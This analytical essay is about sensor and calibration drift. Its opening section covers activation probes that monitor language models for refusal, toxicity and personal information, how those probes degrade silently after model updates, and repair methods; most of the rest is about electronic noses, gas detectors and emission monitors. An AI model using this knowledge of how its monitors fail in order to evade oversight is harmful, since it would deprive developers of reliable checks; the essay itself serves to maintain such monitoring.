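When an update to the network degrades a probe, a developer can run the same prompts through the old and new networks, fit a map from the new activations to the old ones, and apply the old probe to the mapped activations. The prompts need no labels. This is essentially direct standardization with prompts in place of transfer samples, though that comparison is an inference. Duan tried the method on 216 cases, of which 111 needed repair. All 111 repairs succeeded by a lenient criterion, recovering half the lost AUROC, but typical results were much better than that. For personal information, the repaired probes reached an AUROC of 0.853 to 0.861, compared with 0.855 before the update.

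Shire and Kim found that such maps preserved the AUROC, but the threshold was again unreliable and often gave a different false-alarm rate. With ridge regression, a standard way to fit the map, the rate was too high or too low by a factor of more than 1.5 in all 27 tests. With a map restricted to a rotation-like transformation, it was off by that much in 13 of 27. Developers should therefore reset a probe's threshold after realigning it.

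Bakker and Louizos avoid fitting a map. They choose a fixed set of anchor prompts, typically 300, and describe each new prompt by how far its activations point away from those of each anchor:

r(x) = [angle(x, a₁), angle(x, a₂), …, angle(x, a₃₀₀)]

The probe learns from these 300 angles instead of the raw activations. In the main version, x and the anchors each combine activations from every layer, so there is no need to match layers between networks.

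Suppose that, in two dimensions, a prompt points at 50° and two anchors point at 10° and 100°. The angles between the prompt and the anchors are then 40° and 50°. If another network's representations are all rotated by 30°, the prompt points at 80° and the anchors at 40° and 130°, but the angles are still 40° and 50°. The list of angles also has the same length for any network, however many numbers its layers contain.

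Anchors and direct standardization both require samples that both systems have processed. Direct standardization uses them to estimate a matrix, which has nearly 13 million entries for a layer of 3,584 numbers. It can make an existing probe usable again. Anchors require no estimation when the network changes, but the developer has to train the probe on angles from the start.

The method can transfer a probe between networks that different companies trained separately. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B have layers of the same size, yet ordinary probes moved between them performed at chance. Anchored probes kept at least 85% of their advantage over chance, on average, in each group of tasks. But some transfers clearly failed. Probes that predicted whether a model would solve a mathematics problem scored an AUROC of only 0.524 when moved to GPT-OSS-20B, while a probe trained on that model reached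 0.787. Losses were also larger when Bakker and Louizos fixed the false-alarm rate at 10% and measured how many cases the probes detected.

For updates to a single model, the figures below show how much AUROC the XSTest probes lost after refusal training.

| Probe | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, one layer | 0.080–0.098 | 0.048–0.081 |
| Anchored, one layer | 0.040–0.074 | 0.065–0.130 |
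| Anchored, six layers combined | 0.033–0.042 | 0.001–0.012 |

The combined version was clearly the most stable, but the preserved angles in the example above do not explain why. The anchors in this test kept their activations from the old model, so a common rotation would not cancel out. It should cancel if the anchors are run through the updated model, but when Bakker and Louizos did this, the combined probes did about as well in some tests and worse in others. On the larger model, anchored probes that read one layer did worse than ordinary probes, so much of the benefit may come from combining layers.

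Old anchor readings would be a poor choice for a worn sensor. In the two-sensor example, wear moves gas A's reading from (2, 1) to (0.6, 1). The new reading is 32° from the old one but only 4° from gas B's old reading, (1, 2), so an angle-based classifier would probably label it B. If the operator measures both gases again to get new anchors, a new sample of gas A is 0° from gas A's anchor and 22° from gas B's, and the classifier can identify it correctly. This requires fresh samples of both gases, as direct standardization would. Angles also ignore the overall strength of a signal, so they cannot indicate concentration.

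### The simulated collapse at "one degree"

Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) reported in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* that simulated drift of about 1° cut the AUROC of a frozen toxicity classifier from 0.85 to 0.50, which is chance. They scaled the activations for each comment to length one, added random noise and scaled the result back to length one, rather than updating a model.

The noise was much larger than 1°. It had a standard deviation of 0.02 in each of 896 coordinates, independently, so its total length was about

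√896 × 0.02 ≈ 0.60

In 896 dimensions, random noise is almost perpendicular to the original vector, so noise of length 0.60 turns the vector by about arctan(0.60), or 31°. Scaling the result back to length one does not undo the turn. The team would have had to divide the noise by √896 to get a turn of about 1°. Their estimate of the signal-to-noise ratio uses 896 × 0.02², which is the square of the undivided noise's length.

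The 1° figure does fit another version of the simulation, which adds one fixed vector of length 0.02 to every comment's activations. This shifts every score by the same amount, so the ranking and therefore the AUROC should hardly change. But Sahoo and colleagues report that the AUROC falls to near chance in this version at its largest setting, which is hard to reconcile with their formula.

A turn of 31° is plausible in size. In Tsatsos's preliminary run, distillation turned the activations for individual prompts by roughly 16° to 38° on average, depending on the model. But training changes the activations for similar prompts in related ways, which leaves much of their arrangement intact. The simulation instead moved every comment in its own random direction, which blurs the classes together in a way that no recalibration could undo. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that real updates may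 behave differently.

They also conclude that training a model as an assistant makes its activations harder to classify. Their base model had 0.6 billion parameters and their assistant model had 4 billion, so size could equally explain the result.

The simulation does illustrate how a probe can fail without a matching drop in confidence. Accuracy fell to 52%, but average confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73, and 72% of the errors had a confidence of at least 0.8. A probe's confidence depends on how far its score is from zero, and noise can push a score well past zero to the wrong side. The worn sensor in the two-gas example also led to wrong labels with high confidence.

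### Stored weights do not age

Unlike a metal-oxide sensor, a network's stored weights stay the same until someone replaces them. A model update is therefore much more like swapping one sensor array for another than like ageing. Even the steady decline that Ravulapalli and Chadha measured occurred across separate saved versions, each of which a developer could test or restore.

This makes maintenance much easier. Before releasing an update, a developer can compare the probe's scores on both versions, reset the threshold and, if necessary, retrain the probe. If the probe still fails, the developer can keep the old version in service, an option that the operator of an ageing electronic nose doesn't have. Reference samples are also easier to supply for a language model, since a stored prompt never runs out and gives the network the same input each time.

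The advantage depends on who controls the update. Shire and Kim assume an operator who receives new versions on someone else's schedule and does not know how they were trained. Such an operator can still test each version, but only after learning that it has arrived. Engineers could also fail to apply a testing rule to a quantized model if they see quantization as a way to save memory and not as a new version. The measured losses from quantization were usually small, but Duan still recommends spot checks.

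A model's inputs can change even when its weights are fixed. Tsatsos set a threshold that caught 90% of the unsafe prompts in XSTest. With the same models and the same kind of probe, that threshold caught 19% to 34% of the toxic prompts in the other benchmark. This loss was far larger than any he measured between a model and its successor, and it happened without a model update that could have prompted a test.

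## Field records of electronic noses and spectrometers

Outside the laboratory, an electronic nose's sensors age while the odours they measure also change. Researchers at the University of Liège took two air samples from the same spot in a composting shelter on different days and found about 200 compounds in each, but the profiles clearly differed. A classifier for compost odour must therefore accept a wide range of patterns, which makes it harder to tell drift from ordinary variation.

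### Tin-oxide sensors near compost and a printing works

The Liège group has one of the longest field records. In *Monitoring malodours in the environment with an electronic nose*, Romain and Nicolas describe training a device for each site. An operator stayed at the site for hours at a time over several days and matched changes in the signals to what they could smell. The group had to repeat this work for every new application.

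Romain, Nicolas and Andre (2002), in *Three years experiment with the same tin oxide sensor arrays*, tested their models on the same odour sources three years after calibration. Two later papers report that accuracy in the group's drift research fell from 98% to 20%. Dentoni, Capelli and colleagues (2012), in *Development of an Electronic Nose for Environmental Odour Monitoring*, say the drop took four years, while *Electronic Noses and Their Applications for Sensory and Analytical Measurements* says it took three. Both papers mention retraining during the monitoring period as a remedy.

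Romain and Nicolas looked for a correction that needed less work. There is no commercial standard for compost odour, so they used ethanol, which is cheap, stable and easy to reproduce. They measured it repeatedly, estimated how fast each sensor's response was drifting, and multiplied that sensor's later readings by a factor to compensate for the drift. They compared this with two corrections that estimate a single direction of drift across the whole array.

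The test used 63 measurements of compost and printing-works odours, collected over 22 months with five sensors. The F-ratio in the table divides the variation between the two odours by the variation within each, so a higher ratio means better separation.

| Correction | F-ratio |
|---|---|
| None | 33 |
| Each sensor separately | 56 |
| Whole array, partial least squares | 26 |
| Whole array, principal components | 18 |

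Both whole-array corrections performed worse than no correction. Romain and Nicolas explain that a direction reflecting only drift is very difficult to find in field data. The 2002 paper, by contrast, had concluded that a principal-component correction should work in the field if "handled with some care".

The old classifier suddenly failed when the group replaced worn sensors with new ones of the same models. It still recognised all the clean air samples, but only 40% of the ethanol samples and 33% of the compost samples. Correcting each sensor separately raised both figures to 100%. That is a good result for a two-year record, but the test included only one real odour, and the group had also used ethanol for the correction.

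Compost was also a favourable case for measuring how strong an odour is. Odour units count how many times air must be diluted before an average person can only just smell it. For one sensor, the group fitted

odour concentration = 1 + 9352 × (G − 0.0219)

where G is the sensor's conductance in kilosiemens. The line explained 88% of the variation. An alarm set at 700 odour units would go off at a conductance of about 0.097. If ageing then cut the sensor's response by 20% and left its baseline unchanged, the alarm would stay silent until the true level reached about 875.

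At the printing works, however, the sensors did not respond in proportion to what people could smell, because many of the vapours in the air have no smell. Romain and Nicolas concluded that they could not use the device to monitor odour there.

The hardware lasted fairly well. Romain and Nicolas tracked some sensors for seven years. After more than a year of field tests, they judged metal-oxide sensors the best type for long-term use.

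### A landfill where two odours changed places

In *Drift Compensation on Electronic Nose Data* (2021), Bax, Prudenza and colleagues followed an electronic nose with six metal-oxide sensors through three sampling campaigns at a landfill. It had to distinguish fresh waste, landfill gas, exhaust from the gas burner, and leachate, the liquid that drains from waste. A classifier trained on the 2017 samples was 86% accurate within that campaign but only 55% accurate in 2019. Because there were few samples, the 95% confidence intervals are wide, from 62% to 95% for 2017 and from 43% to 65% for 2019.

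The classifier labelled every leachate sample as fresh waste and every fresh-waste sample as leachate, much like the exchanged patterns in the earlier two-gas example. The landfill swap was easier to notice because the readings as a whole had also shifted between campaigns. Unlabelled data could have revealed that shift, but not which labels were wrong.

This happened even though the instrument regularly measured a reference gas. Dentoni and colleagues describe an earlier version that measures a standard gas for about two hours a day and expresses every other reading relative to it. At the landfill the reference was butanol, and Bax and colleagues note that the correction removed drift only for odours chemically similar to butanol. The ethanol correction in Liège may have worked better because the odours there were fewer and more distinct.

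The team then tried a form of orthogonal signal correction, which removes variation unrelated to the odour labels. They fitted it to the 2017 and 2018 data, where it raised cross-validated accuracy from 66% to 91%. Accuracy was 75% on the 2019 samples, which is the better guide to future use because those samples had not been used to fit the correction. Some of the improvement from 55% to 75% may come from the extra year of training samples.

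Removing three or four components instead of one made fresh waste and leachate indistinguishable. Bax and colleagues conclude that the method can lengthen the time between recalibrations but cannot replace them. That could still save money, because the landfill's permit requires seasonal monitoring and the team would otherwise have to recalibrate before each campaign.

### A waste plant where clean air still looked right

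Ratti and Capelli (2026), in *Data processing approaches for sensors humidity and drift compensation*, tested a commercial device for use at the boundary of a plant that turns food and garden waste into biomethane and compost. They trained it on samples from March to September 2024 and tested it on samples from March and July 2025. One sensor's resistance in clean air changed drastically after training.

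| Model | Overall accuracy | Clean air | Biogas | Other waste odours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 44% | 100% | 89% | 4% |
| Four corrected versions | 88–93% | 100% | 82–97% | 80–91% |

An operator who tested the uncorrected classifier only with clean air would have found nothing wrong. Its estimates of odour strength had also failed, staying nearly constant whatever the sample.

The corrections estimate what each sensor would read in clean air at the current humidity, then express the actual reading relative to that estimate. Two versions fit the estimate to only the most recent clean-air data, so it follows the sensor as it ages. The other two use several months of data and orthogonal signal correction. The versions that use recent data need no new labelled odours, but someone has to know when the air was odour-free. If a faint smell persisted for weeks, the software might treat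 it as part of the clean-air baseline.

Even after correction, the strength estimates narrowly missed the precision that the standard requires of human smell panels. The four versions scored between 3.4 and 4.0, above the limit of 3. The classification results also rest on less evidence than the number of readings suggests, because Ratti and Capelli made 194 diluted odour samples from only 51 originals.

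The plant's biofilter, which is meant to clean the exhaust air, was working badly, so its odour closely resembled that of the waste halls. Ratti and Capelli merged the two categories. Recalibrating the sensors could not have separated them, because the odours themselves differed so little.

### Port networks without a measured error rate

The largest installations are in Dutch ports. Port of Rotterdam (2021) counted 250 electronic noses in its area. The network around Amsterdam's port began on 1 September 2015 with 39 fixed devices, according to *Jaarrapportage GeurinZicht 2017*, a yearly report by the regional environment agency, Omgevingsdienst Noordzeekanaalgebied. Each device has four sensors, and software compares their combined response with a library of substances that ships often carry. *Jaarverslag eNose-netwerk Noordzeekanaalgebied en Amsterdam-Rijnkanaal* reports that the devices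 detect fuel vapours well but cocoa and coffee poorly, and cannot measure concentrations.

In *Jaarverslag eNose-netwerk Noordzeekanaalgebied en Amsterdam-Rijnkanaal 2020*, Battem, van der Meij and Thomas compared readings from the Amsterdam network with residents' complaints. A model selected the complaints that a nearby device was most likely to have registered, and analysts then searched the readings by hand for peaks or unusual patterns.

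| Complaints examined | Clear signal | Slight signal | Nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 318, source not considered | 34% | 25% | 41% |
| 347, matched to three known companies | 62% | 16% | 22% |

These percentages are not error rates, because a device can miss an odour when the wind carries it elsewhere, when it is too diluted, or when the sensors don't respond to it. Residents can also report the wrong place or time. Drift would add to the misses, but this comparison could not separate it from the other causes.

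The number of alarms is just as ambiguous. Alarms rose from 3,003 in 2019 to 8,619 in 2020, and a single device produced 5,596 of them. The agency traced the alarms to a waste company that was storing and processing an unusually large heap of incinerator ash after a partial shutdown, but a broken sensor could easily look the same.

Independent checks were less common for ships that release leftover cargo vapours while sailing. In the second half of 2020, the agency passed 51 alerts about these ships to the police and the national inspectorate, which completed their follow-up of 16.

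After an evaluation in early 2017, the partners wanted to keep the network because it gave insight into possible improvements, according to Provincie Noord-Holland's *Convenant eNose-netwerk 2018-2020* (2017). In the nearby IJmond region, home to a large steelworks, the number of devices grew from 33 in 2020 to 90 by the end of 2022, according to Omgevingsdienst Noordzeekanaalgebied's *Jaarrapportage eNose-netwerk Noordzeekanaalgebied 2022* (2023). Rotterdam's industry was more cautious. In a planning document for 2015–2018, the business association Deltalinqs wanted a finished system before any major expansion and said that companies would not contribute to the cost.

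In April 2026 the province of Noord-Holland and the port of Amsterdam invited bids to supply and run an odour-monitoring network (Provincie Noord-Holland, *Dienstverlening gasmonitoring en datalevering binnen een industrieel havengebied*, 2026). The acceptance criteria, in *Bijlage 13*, require the sensors and network to be running 98% of the time and the system to detect a wide range of substances, including coffee, but they set no minimum accuracy or recalibration schedule. The criteria draw on only some of the full requirements, so the contract may cover accuracy and recalibration elsewhere. An uptime target alone offers little protection against silent failure, because a drifted sensor that sends data all day still meets it.

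Chew, Mahmud and Singh (2025), in *Autonomous Hazardous Gas Detection Systems*, describe electronic noses as "largely confined to laboratory settings". The Dutch networks show that this is too strong a claim about where the devices are used, though it is more accurate about where their performance has been proven.

### Breath tests and the people who give them

Breath is hard to use for checking a sensor because it varies between people and does not keep. Scarlata, Finamore and colleagues (2020) note in *The Role of Electronic Noses in Phenotyping Patients* that the compounds in stored breath decline within hours, at a rate that depends on the bag. A clinic therefore cannot store a patient's breath and measure it again a year later.

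Scarlata and colleagues cite work by Bos and others that found significant sensor drift over one year. Bos's team proposed using linear regression to convert the readings into standardised residuals. In a simple version, the software fits a straight line to each sensor's readings over time and keeps only the distance from that line:

r = (x − (a + bt)) / s

Here x is the reading, t the date, a and b describe the line, and s is the typical scatter around it.

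The order in which people are measured can distort this correction. Suppose a stable sensor reads 10 for healthy people and 12 for patients. If a study measures only healthy people for six months and then only patients for six months, the fitted line will rise, and the correction will remove three-quarters of the difference between the groups. If the study measures both groups throughout the year, the correction will preserve the difference. The wind-tunnel recordings had a similar weakness.

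Some variation in breath readings comes from the person being tested rather than the instrument. Scarlata and colleagues describe a study by Incalzi and others, who measured healthy people and patients with chronic lung disease using the same kind of sensor. Readings were less reproducible in the patients, which Incalzi's team attributed to the disease rather than to drift.

The person giving the test can also introduce errors. Food, smoking, exercise and the speed of exhalation affect the result, so staff have to prepare people properly and collect the breath the same way each time. In February 2021, Amsterdam's public health service suspended a COVID-19 breath test after it had missed infections. The missed infections alone do not show whether the sensors, the classifier or the staff were at fault. Testing the device with a known gas would help check the sensors, and a repeat breath sample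 taken by a second trained person would help check the procedure.

### Cheap air sensors beside reference stations

In air-quality networks, researchers can check cheap sensors in ordinary outdoor air against official stations, which accurately measure some of the same pollutants. Odour and breath monitoring lack such an independent reference. The cheap sensors usually measure one pollutant and are not electronic noses.

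RIVM (2026), the Dutch public health institute, studied a dense network of particulate sensors run by a residents' group in and around Rotterdam. The sensors measured large-scale patterns well and sometimes showed local differences, but the researchers needed more local information to identify a source reliably.

In a separate publication, RIVM explains that a single cheap sensor can be too uncertain to measure small differences in concentration, although it can often detect a strong source nearby, such as a barbecue. Several sensors that show the same pattern are more reliable because their errors partly cancel out.

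Averaging reduces only errors that differ between sensors. If 16 sensors each have an independent random error of 8 units, their average has a random error of 8/√16, or 2 units. If damp air also makes all of them read 5 units too high, the average is still 5 units too high. Gas sensors can share errors in this way, as in the earlier experiment where humidity distorted 32 sensors of one model almost identically. The readings in a network can therefore agree and still be wrong, and comparing them with a reference station can reveal the error.

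### Grain analysers with one shared calibration

Near-infrared grain analysers have much better calibration support than electronic noses. These spectrometers estimate protein and moisture from the light that a grain sample absorbs. Grain buyers and inspectors in countries such as Denmark and the United States have used networks of them for decades. A central laboratory analyses grain samples by a slower reference method, uses the results to maintain a shared calibration, and compares field instruments with its own.

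Grain suits this system because a laboratory can dry, store, divide and post it. The task is also fairly stable. New varieties and harvests change the spectra, but the laboratory can add them to the calibration, and the definition of protein content doesn't change from year to year.

The table compares the cases. The comparison is an inference, since the sources each describe only their own field.

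| Case | Access to known samples | Stability of the task | Central maintenance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liège compost studies | Ethanol, plus odours identified by an operator | Low: composition changes daily | By the research group |
| Landfill and waste plant | New samples from each source, measured by a smell panel | Low: sources and equipment change | By researchers, between campaigns |
| Dutch port networks | Few: mainly complaints and site visits | Low: new sources appear | Shared data, but no published accuracy checks |
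| Breath tests | Few: real breath does not keep | Low: people and diseases vary | Depends on the device and clinic |
| Cheap air sensors | Nearby reference stations | Higher: one defined pollutant | Depends on the network |
| Grain analysers | Stored grain with laboratory results | High: the same few quantities | Central laboratory and shared calibration |

Grain analysers have all three advantages, so we can't tell from their record which one matters most. They also measure absorbed light, so they have no hot reactive surface for the sample to poison. An electronic-nose network with a similar central laboratory would still have less stable sensors, and it would have no reference sample that could be sent to every site the way a sack of grain can.

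### The instruments that nobody reports on

Published field records probably make electronic noses look more durable than they are, because a research group can write about a device it still maintains, while a company that switches one off has little reason to publish the result. Even the poor figures from the landfill and the waste plant appeared in papers that also presented a correction for drift.

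Most testing also happens too early to catch ageing. *Monitoring odour emissions from an oil & gas plant* reports that researchers typically test odour monitors in the laboratory before installation, and that its own test of a working network was unusual. In *A Temperature-Modulated Digital MOX Sensor as a Compact Alternative*, Catullo, Bax and colleagues (2026) report 100% accuracy for a six-sensor array on landfill odours, based on 80 measurements of 10 independent samples. They still have to test the array's models for drift in long field campaigns. They also note that environmental permits increasingly require networks of such instruments at site boundaries.

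Estimating how often electronic noses fail in service would require a list of all the instruments installed in a given year, including those their owners later abandoned. Without such a list, the only record of a device that failed after six months may be the paper that reported its initial accuracy.

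## Routine checks with known samples: rules and results

People regularly check portable gas detectors and chimney monitors in use by giving them a known gas and comparing the reading with the correct value. Most electronic noses in the field lack such a routine. Its value depends on whether a rule requires it, whether operators follow it and whether it catches failures. Rules are easy to find, but there is much less evidence on compliance and results.

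### Gas detectors before each day's use

Workers carry portable detectors to warn them of gases they may not see or smell. Inst Tools' *What is Bump Testing* separates three procedures:

- A bump test is a brief exposure to test gas, to see whether the sensor responds and the alarm sounds.
- A calibration check compares the reading with the gas's known concentration.
- A full calibration adjusts the detector until the two agree.

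A detector can pass a bump test and still be dangerously inaccurate. Suppose a hydrogen sulphide detector is set to sound its alarm at 10 parts per million (ppm), and the test gas contains 25 ppm. A sensor that has lost half its sensitivity reads 12.5 ppm and sounds the alarm, so it passes. In use, the alarm would not sound until the true level reached 20 ppm.

In September 2013, the US workplace safety regulator, OSHA, issued a bulletin on testing portable gas monitors. The bulletin is advisory and creates no new legal obligations, though other workplace rules can still apply, according to a trade magazine reprint, ISHN's *OSHA's info bulletin for calibrating and testing direct-reading portable gas monitors* (2014). It refers employers to the manufacturer's recommendations.

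The International Safety Equipment Association (ISEA) recommends a bump test or full calibration before each day's use. ISHN's *Full calibration vs. bump gas test* explains that ISEA is a trade association of equipment manufacturers. A detector that fails the bump test needs a full calibration before anyone uses it. ISEA also advises more frequent tests where the air contains sensor poisons.

It is hard to find independent figures on how many detectors fail these tests or how many employers carry them out. Manufacturers are well placed to collect such data, but they sell the detectors and test equipment, so their figures would need outside confirmation. A bump test will expose a completely dead sensor, but that helps only if someone acts on the result. The silicone factory in Waukegan had not replaced its poisoned detectors before the explosion there.

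### Chimney monitors under EN 14181

The European standard EN 14181 covers permanently installed monitors that measure pollutants in chimney gas. In the UK it is mandatory for waste incinerators, large combustion plants and any other site where the regulator asks for it, according to the testing company SOCOTEC's *General Requirements for EN14181 CEM Systems* (2020). The Environment Agency's *Monitoring stack emissions* (2025), the official guidance for England, describes the standard's four stages. QAL stands for quality assurance level.

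| Stage | What happens | When |
|---|---|---|
| QAL1 | Certification that this type of monitor is accurate enough for the plant | Before installation |
| QAL2 | At least 15 measurements beside a reference method, over at least three days | After installation, at least every five years and after major changes |
| QAL3 | Zero and span checks | Weekly with a CUSUM chart; with a Shewhart chart, at intervals based on certification tests |
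| Annual surveillance test | At least five measurements beside the reference method | Every year |

QAL1 ties a monitor's certified range to the emission limit because certification allows errors in proportion to the range. If other gases are allowed to distort the reading by up to 4% of the range, the error can reach 3 mg/m³ on a monitor certified up to 75 mg/m³, and 8 mg/m³ on one certified up to 200 mg/m³. For an incinerator, the certified range should be no more than 1.5 times the daily limit.

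In QAL2, an accredited laboratory measures the chimney gas while the monitor measures it too. The laboratory then fits a line:

reference value = a + b × monitor reading

This is slope-and-bias correction, with real chimney gas as the transfer samples. The laboratory also checks how much the corrected readings scatter around the reference values. For nitrogen oxides at an incinerator with a daily limit of 100 mg/m³, the permitted uncertainty is 20 mg/m³ at 95% confidence. The scatter must therefore stay below roughly the corresponding standard deviation, σ₀ = 20/1.96 = 10.2 mg/m³.

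The annual test asks whether the old line still holds. Under EN 14181, it does if the average difference D between monitor and reference satisfies

|D| ≤ σ₀ + t × s_D / √n

where s_D is the standard deviation of the differences, n is the number of measurements and t is a statistical factor, 2.13 for five measurements. If s_D is 4 mg/m³, a monitor that reads 14 mg/m³ too low on average still passes. The annual test is therefore better at catching gross errors than small ones.

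A monitor that fails the test needs an investigation and a new QAL2. The investigators must also consider whether the reference method was wrong, because gases such as hydrogen chloride can be lost in the reference instrument's sampling line.

Emission monitors are hard to check at plants with low emissions. If all the readings are close to zero, a calibration line fitted to them is unreliable, and operators are not allowed to raise emissions deliberately to get a wider range. Laboratories can extend the calibration with test gases, but no artificial material accurately reproduces the effect of dust on a monitor. Some dust monitors can therefore indicate only that something has changed.

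At every QAL2 and annual test, the rules require the laboratory to check whether the operator has been doing the zero and span checks, and to report what it finds. Regulators could use these reports to count missed checks and failed monitors, but published totals are hard to find.

Some evidence suggests that monitors were recalibrated needlessly. One rule required a new QAL2 if more than 5% of a week's readings were above the monitor's calibrated range in more than five weeks between annual tests. Plants with low emissions and occasional spikes kept triggering this rule, and the repeat tests did not improve the calibration. The agency now accepts a threshold of 10%.

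The procedures are still changing. The Environment Agency updated the guidance in September 2026, including the requirements for test gases and for reporting failed annual tests. *Introduction to Quality Assurance of Continuous Emissions Monitoring*, by the equipment maker Gasmet, describes EN 14181 as under active revision.

### Ten span readings on two control charts

Zero and span readings vary slightly even when a monitor is stable, because temperature and pressure change. The English guidance discourages operators from correcting every small deviation. If each reading has an independent random error with standard deviation s, resetting the monitor after every check adds that check's error to the next reading and raises the standard deviation to √2 × s, about 41% more.

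A control chart helps an operator decide when a deviation is large enough to matter. A Shewhart chart judges each reading x_t separately. With an expected value μ, a common rule raises an alarm when

|x_t − μ| > 3s

Many charts also have a warning limit at 2s. A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart adds up small deviations. To detect falling sensitivity, a standard version calculates

C_t = max(0, C_(t−1) + (μ − x_t)/s − k)

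and raises an alarm when C_t exceeds h. The allowance k stops ordinary variation from accumulating, and a second sum does the same for rising readings. Typical values are k = 0.5 and h = 5.

Suppose an operator checks a carbon monoxide monitor every week with gas at 80 mg/m³, and s is 1 mg/m³, the value the guidance suggests for incinerators with a daily limit of 50 mg/m³. The Shewhart warning limit is then 78 mg/m³ and the alarm limit is 77 mg/m³.

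| Week | Span reading | Shewhart result | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.3 | Pass | 0 |
| 2 | 79.8 | Pass | 0 |
| 3 | 80.1 | Pass | 0 |
| 4 | 79.5 | Pass | 0 |
| 5 | 79.2 | Pass | 0.3 |
| 6 | 78.9 | Pass | 0.9 |
| 7 | 78.6 | Pass | 1.8 |
| 8 | 78.7 | Pass | 2.6 |
| 9 | 78.3 | Pass | 3.8 |
| 10 | 78.2 | Pass | 5.1: alarm |

No single reading reaches even the warning limit, but the CUSUM raises an alarm in week 10.

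If readings shift permanently by one standard deviation, a Shewhart chart with limits at 3s takes 44 checks on average to raise an alarm, while this CUSUM takes about 10. On a stable instrument with normally distributed errors, a two-sided CUSUM also raises fewer false alarms, about one every 465 checks compared with one every 370 for the Shewhart chart.

A Shewhart chart detects a sudden sensor failure faster than a CUSUM chart does. After a jump of four standard deviations, it has an 84% chance of raising an alarm at the next check. A CUSUM that starts from zero has only about a 7% chance and usually needs a second reading. Operators can plot the same readings on both charts, though using both will give more false alarms than using either alone.

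### A control chart for eight sensors

Shuba, Kuchmenko and Menzhulina (2021), in *Drift compensation of the electronic nose in the development of instruments*, applied control charts to an electronic nose over six months. The device, which had eight mass-sensitive sensors with coatings that absorb vapour, was meant to analyse blood, urine and condensed breath outside the laboratory. The team used distilled water as a daily standard because these fluids are mostly water. They divided each sensor's signal for a sample by its average signal from three to five measurements of water.

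They monitored stability with an exponentially weighted moving average, which gives recent readings more weight:

z_t = λx_t + (1 − λ)z_(t−1)

Here λ is between 0 and 1. With a small λ, the average responds slowly but picks up small, lasting changes. The team used a multivariate version, which monitors all eight sensors together and accounts for how their readings normally vary.

This suits an electronic nose, because the odour category depends on the joint pattern. Suppose two sensors' reference readings usually rise and fall together, with a correlation ρ of 0.9. Leaving out the averaging over time, the size of a joint deviation is

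T² = (d₁² − 2ρd₁d₂ + d₂²) / (1 − ρ²)

where d₁ and d₂ are the deviations in standard deviations. If both sensors read 1.5 too high, T² is 2.4, which is unremarkable. If one reads 1.5 too high and the other 1.5 too low, T² is 45, far above an alarm limit of about 12. Neither sensor would have triggered its own chart, but the pattern has clearly changed.

Shuba and colleagues report that their approach worked for classifying blood and water samples collected over four months. This supports the daily correction more than the alarm, since testing the alarm would require counting how many known faults it caught. Distilled water is also a limited standard, because a coating could lose its response to a compound in blood while its water readings stayed normal.

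### Deciding which sensor to calibrate next

Most schedules give every instrument the same calibration interval, even though some drift faster than others. In *Not All Those Who Drift Are Lost*, Hurst, Kalinichev and colleagues (2025) kept the total number of calibrations fixed but gave more of them to the sensors whose calibration was most uncertain. They tested this on four dissolved-oxygen sensors, which also age and become poisoned, though they are not electronic noses.

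Each sensor's calibration has two parts, a baseline β₀ and a sensitivity β₁:

oxygen = (signal − β₀) / β₁

After each calibration, the method fits smooth curves to the past values of β₀ and β₁. The curves come with an estimate of their own uncertainty, which the method combines into a score u_i for each sensor. It then sets the target number of calibrations per hour:

f_i = 1/T_max + M(1/T₀ − 1/T_max) × u_i/Σu

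M is the number of sensors, T₀ is the calibration interval if all sensors were treated equally, and T_max is the longest interval allowed. Suppose there are four sensors, T₀ is 50 hours and T_max is 100 hours. If one sensor accounts for 70% of the total uncertainty and the others for 10% each, the first is calibrated about every 26 hours and the others about every 71. To avoid sudden swings, the method moves the intervals only part of the way towards these targets at each update.

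The experiment lasted 17 days, in a tank that switched between air-saturated and oxygen-free water. With the best setting, adaptive scheduling reduced the mean squared error by 11.4% on average compared with calibrating at equal intervals. The gain came mainly from the least stable sensor. When calibrations were frequent, at one every 10 hours, the same setting increased the error by 10%.

The fitted curves worked less well for correcting readings between calibrations. When the method could use later calibrations as well as earlier ones, it cut the squared error by about 90% for one sensor and about 23% for the other three. In live use, where later calibrations don't yet exist, it cut the error by 30% for that one sensor and made almost no difference to the others.

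The method assumes that calibration changes smoothly, so it gives little protection against sudden poisoning. A sensor that has been stable is checked less often, so a sudden fault could go unnoticed for longer. The test also lasted only seventeen days at constant temperature, which gives little evidence of how the method would perform over years outdoors.

### Standards for odour monitors

Regulators in some places already rely on electronic noses. *Evolution of Electronic Noses from Research Objects to Engineered Environmental Odour Monitoring Systems* (Cipriano and Capelli, 2019) describes a landfill where the monitoring system automatically alerted the local authority if the estimated odour concentration stayed above 500 odour units for more than five minutes. The paper also considers whether EN 14181 could be adapted to such devices.

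The main obstacle is finding a suitable reference sample, because real environmental odours are complex mixtures that nobody can reproduce exactly, and reproducible test gases don't fully represent them. Cipriano and Capelli therefore see tests with standard gases as a preliminary to validation in the field. They also point out that any later change to the software formally voids that validation, so the settings should be locked. An electronic nose that adapted itself without labels would presumably need validating again after each update.

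Early standards differed greatly in how much they required. A Dutch agreement from 2012 included no procedure for verifying that a device works. A German guideline from 2018 calls for at least three test gases and allows results to deviate by no more than 30%. Cipriano and Capelli worried that fixed minimum requirements were premature and might hold back a young technology.

Italy's UNI 11761:2023 follows the structure of EN 14181. The manufacturer tests the monitor with reference gases, the user compares it with a human smell panel in the field, and periodic checks follow. These monitors are often used at plant boundaries because of national guidance, but the standard sets no pass marks.

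Brattoli, Cangialosi and colleagues (2026), in *Operational protocol and acceptance criteria for quality assurance*, propose rules for checking electronic noses. They work for companies in the field and tested their protocol on a 32-sensor device at a waste plant. Every six months, they compare the device's estimates with a smell panel's results. An estimate passes if it is within a factor of four of the panel's result, so if the panel finds 400 odour units, anything from 100 to 1,600 is acceptable. The device passes if at least 90% of its estimates do.

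The device passed, with 12 of 13 estimates inside the limits, but the team had started with 19 samples. They excluded one because it was outside the measuring range, three because vapour from the previous sample had carried over, and two because repeat measurements disagreed. Excluding these samples makes the comparison with the panel cleaner, but a monitor in use is also exposed to one odour straight after another. If the five samples with carry-over or inconsistent repeats had counted as failures, the pass rate would have been 67%, low enough to require retraining.

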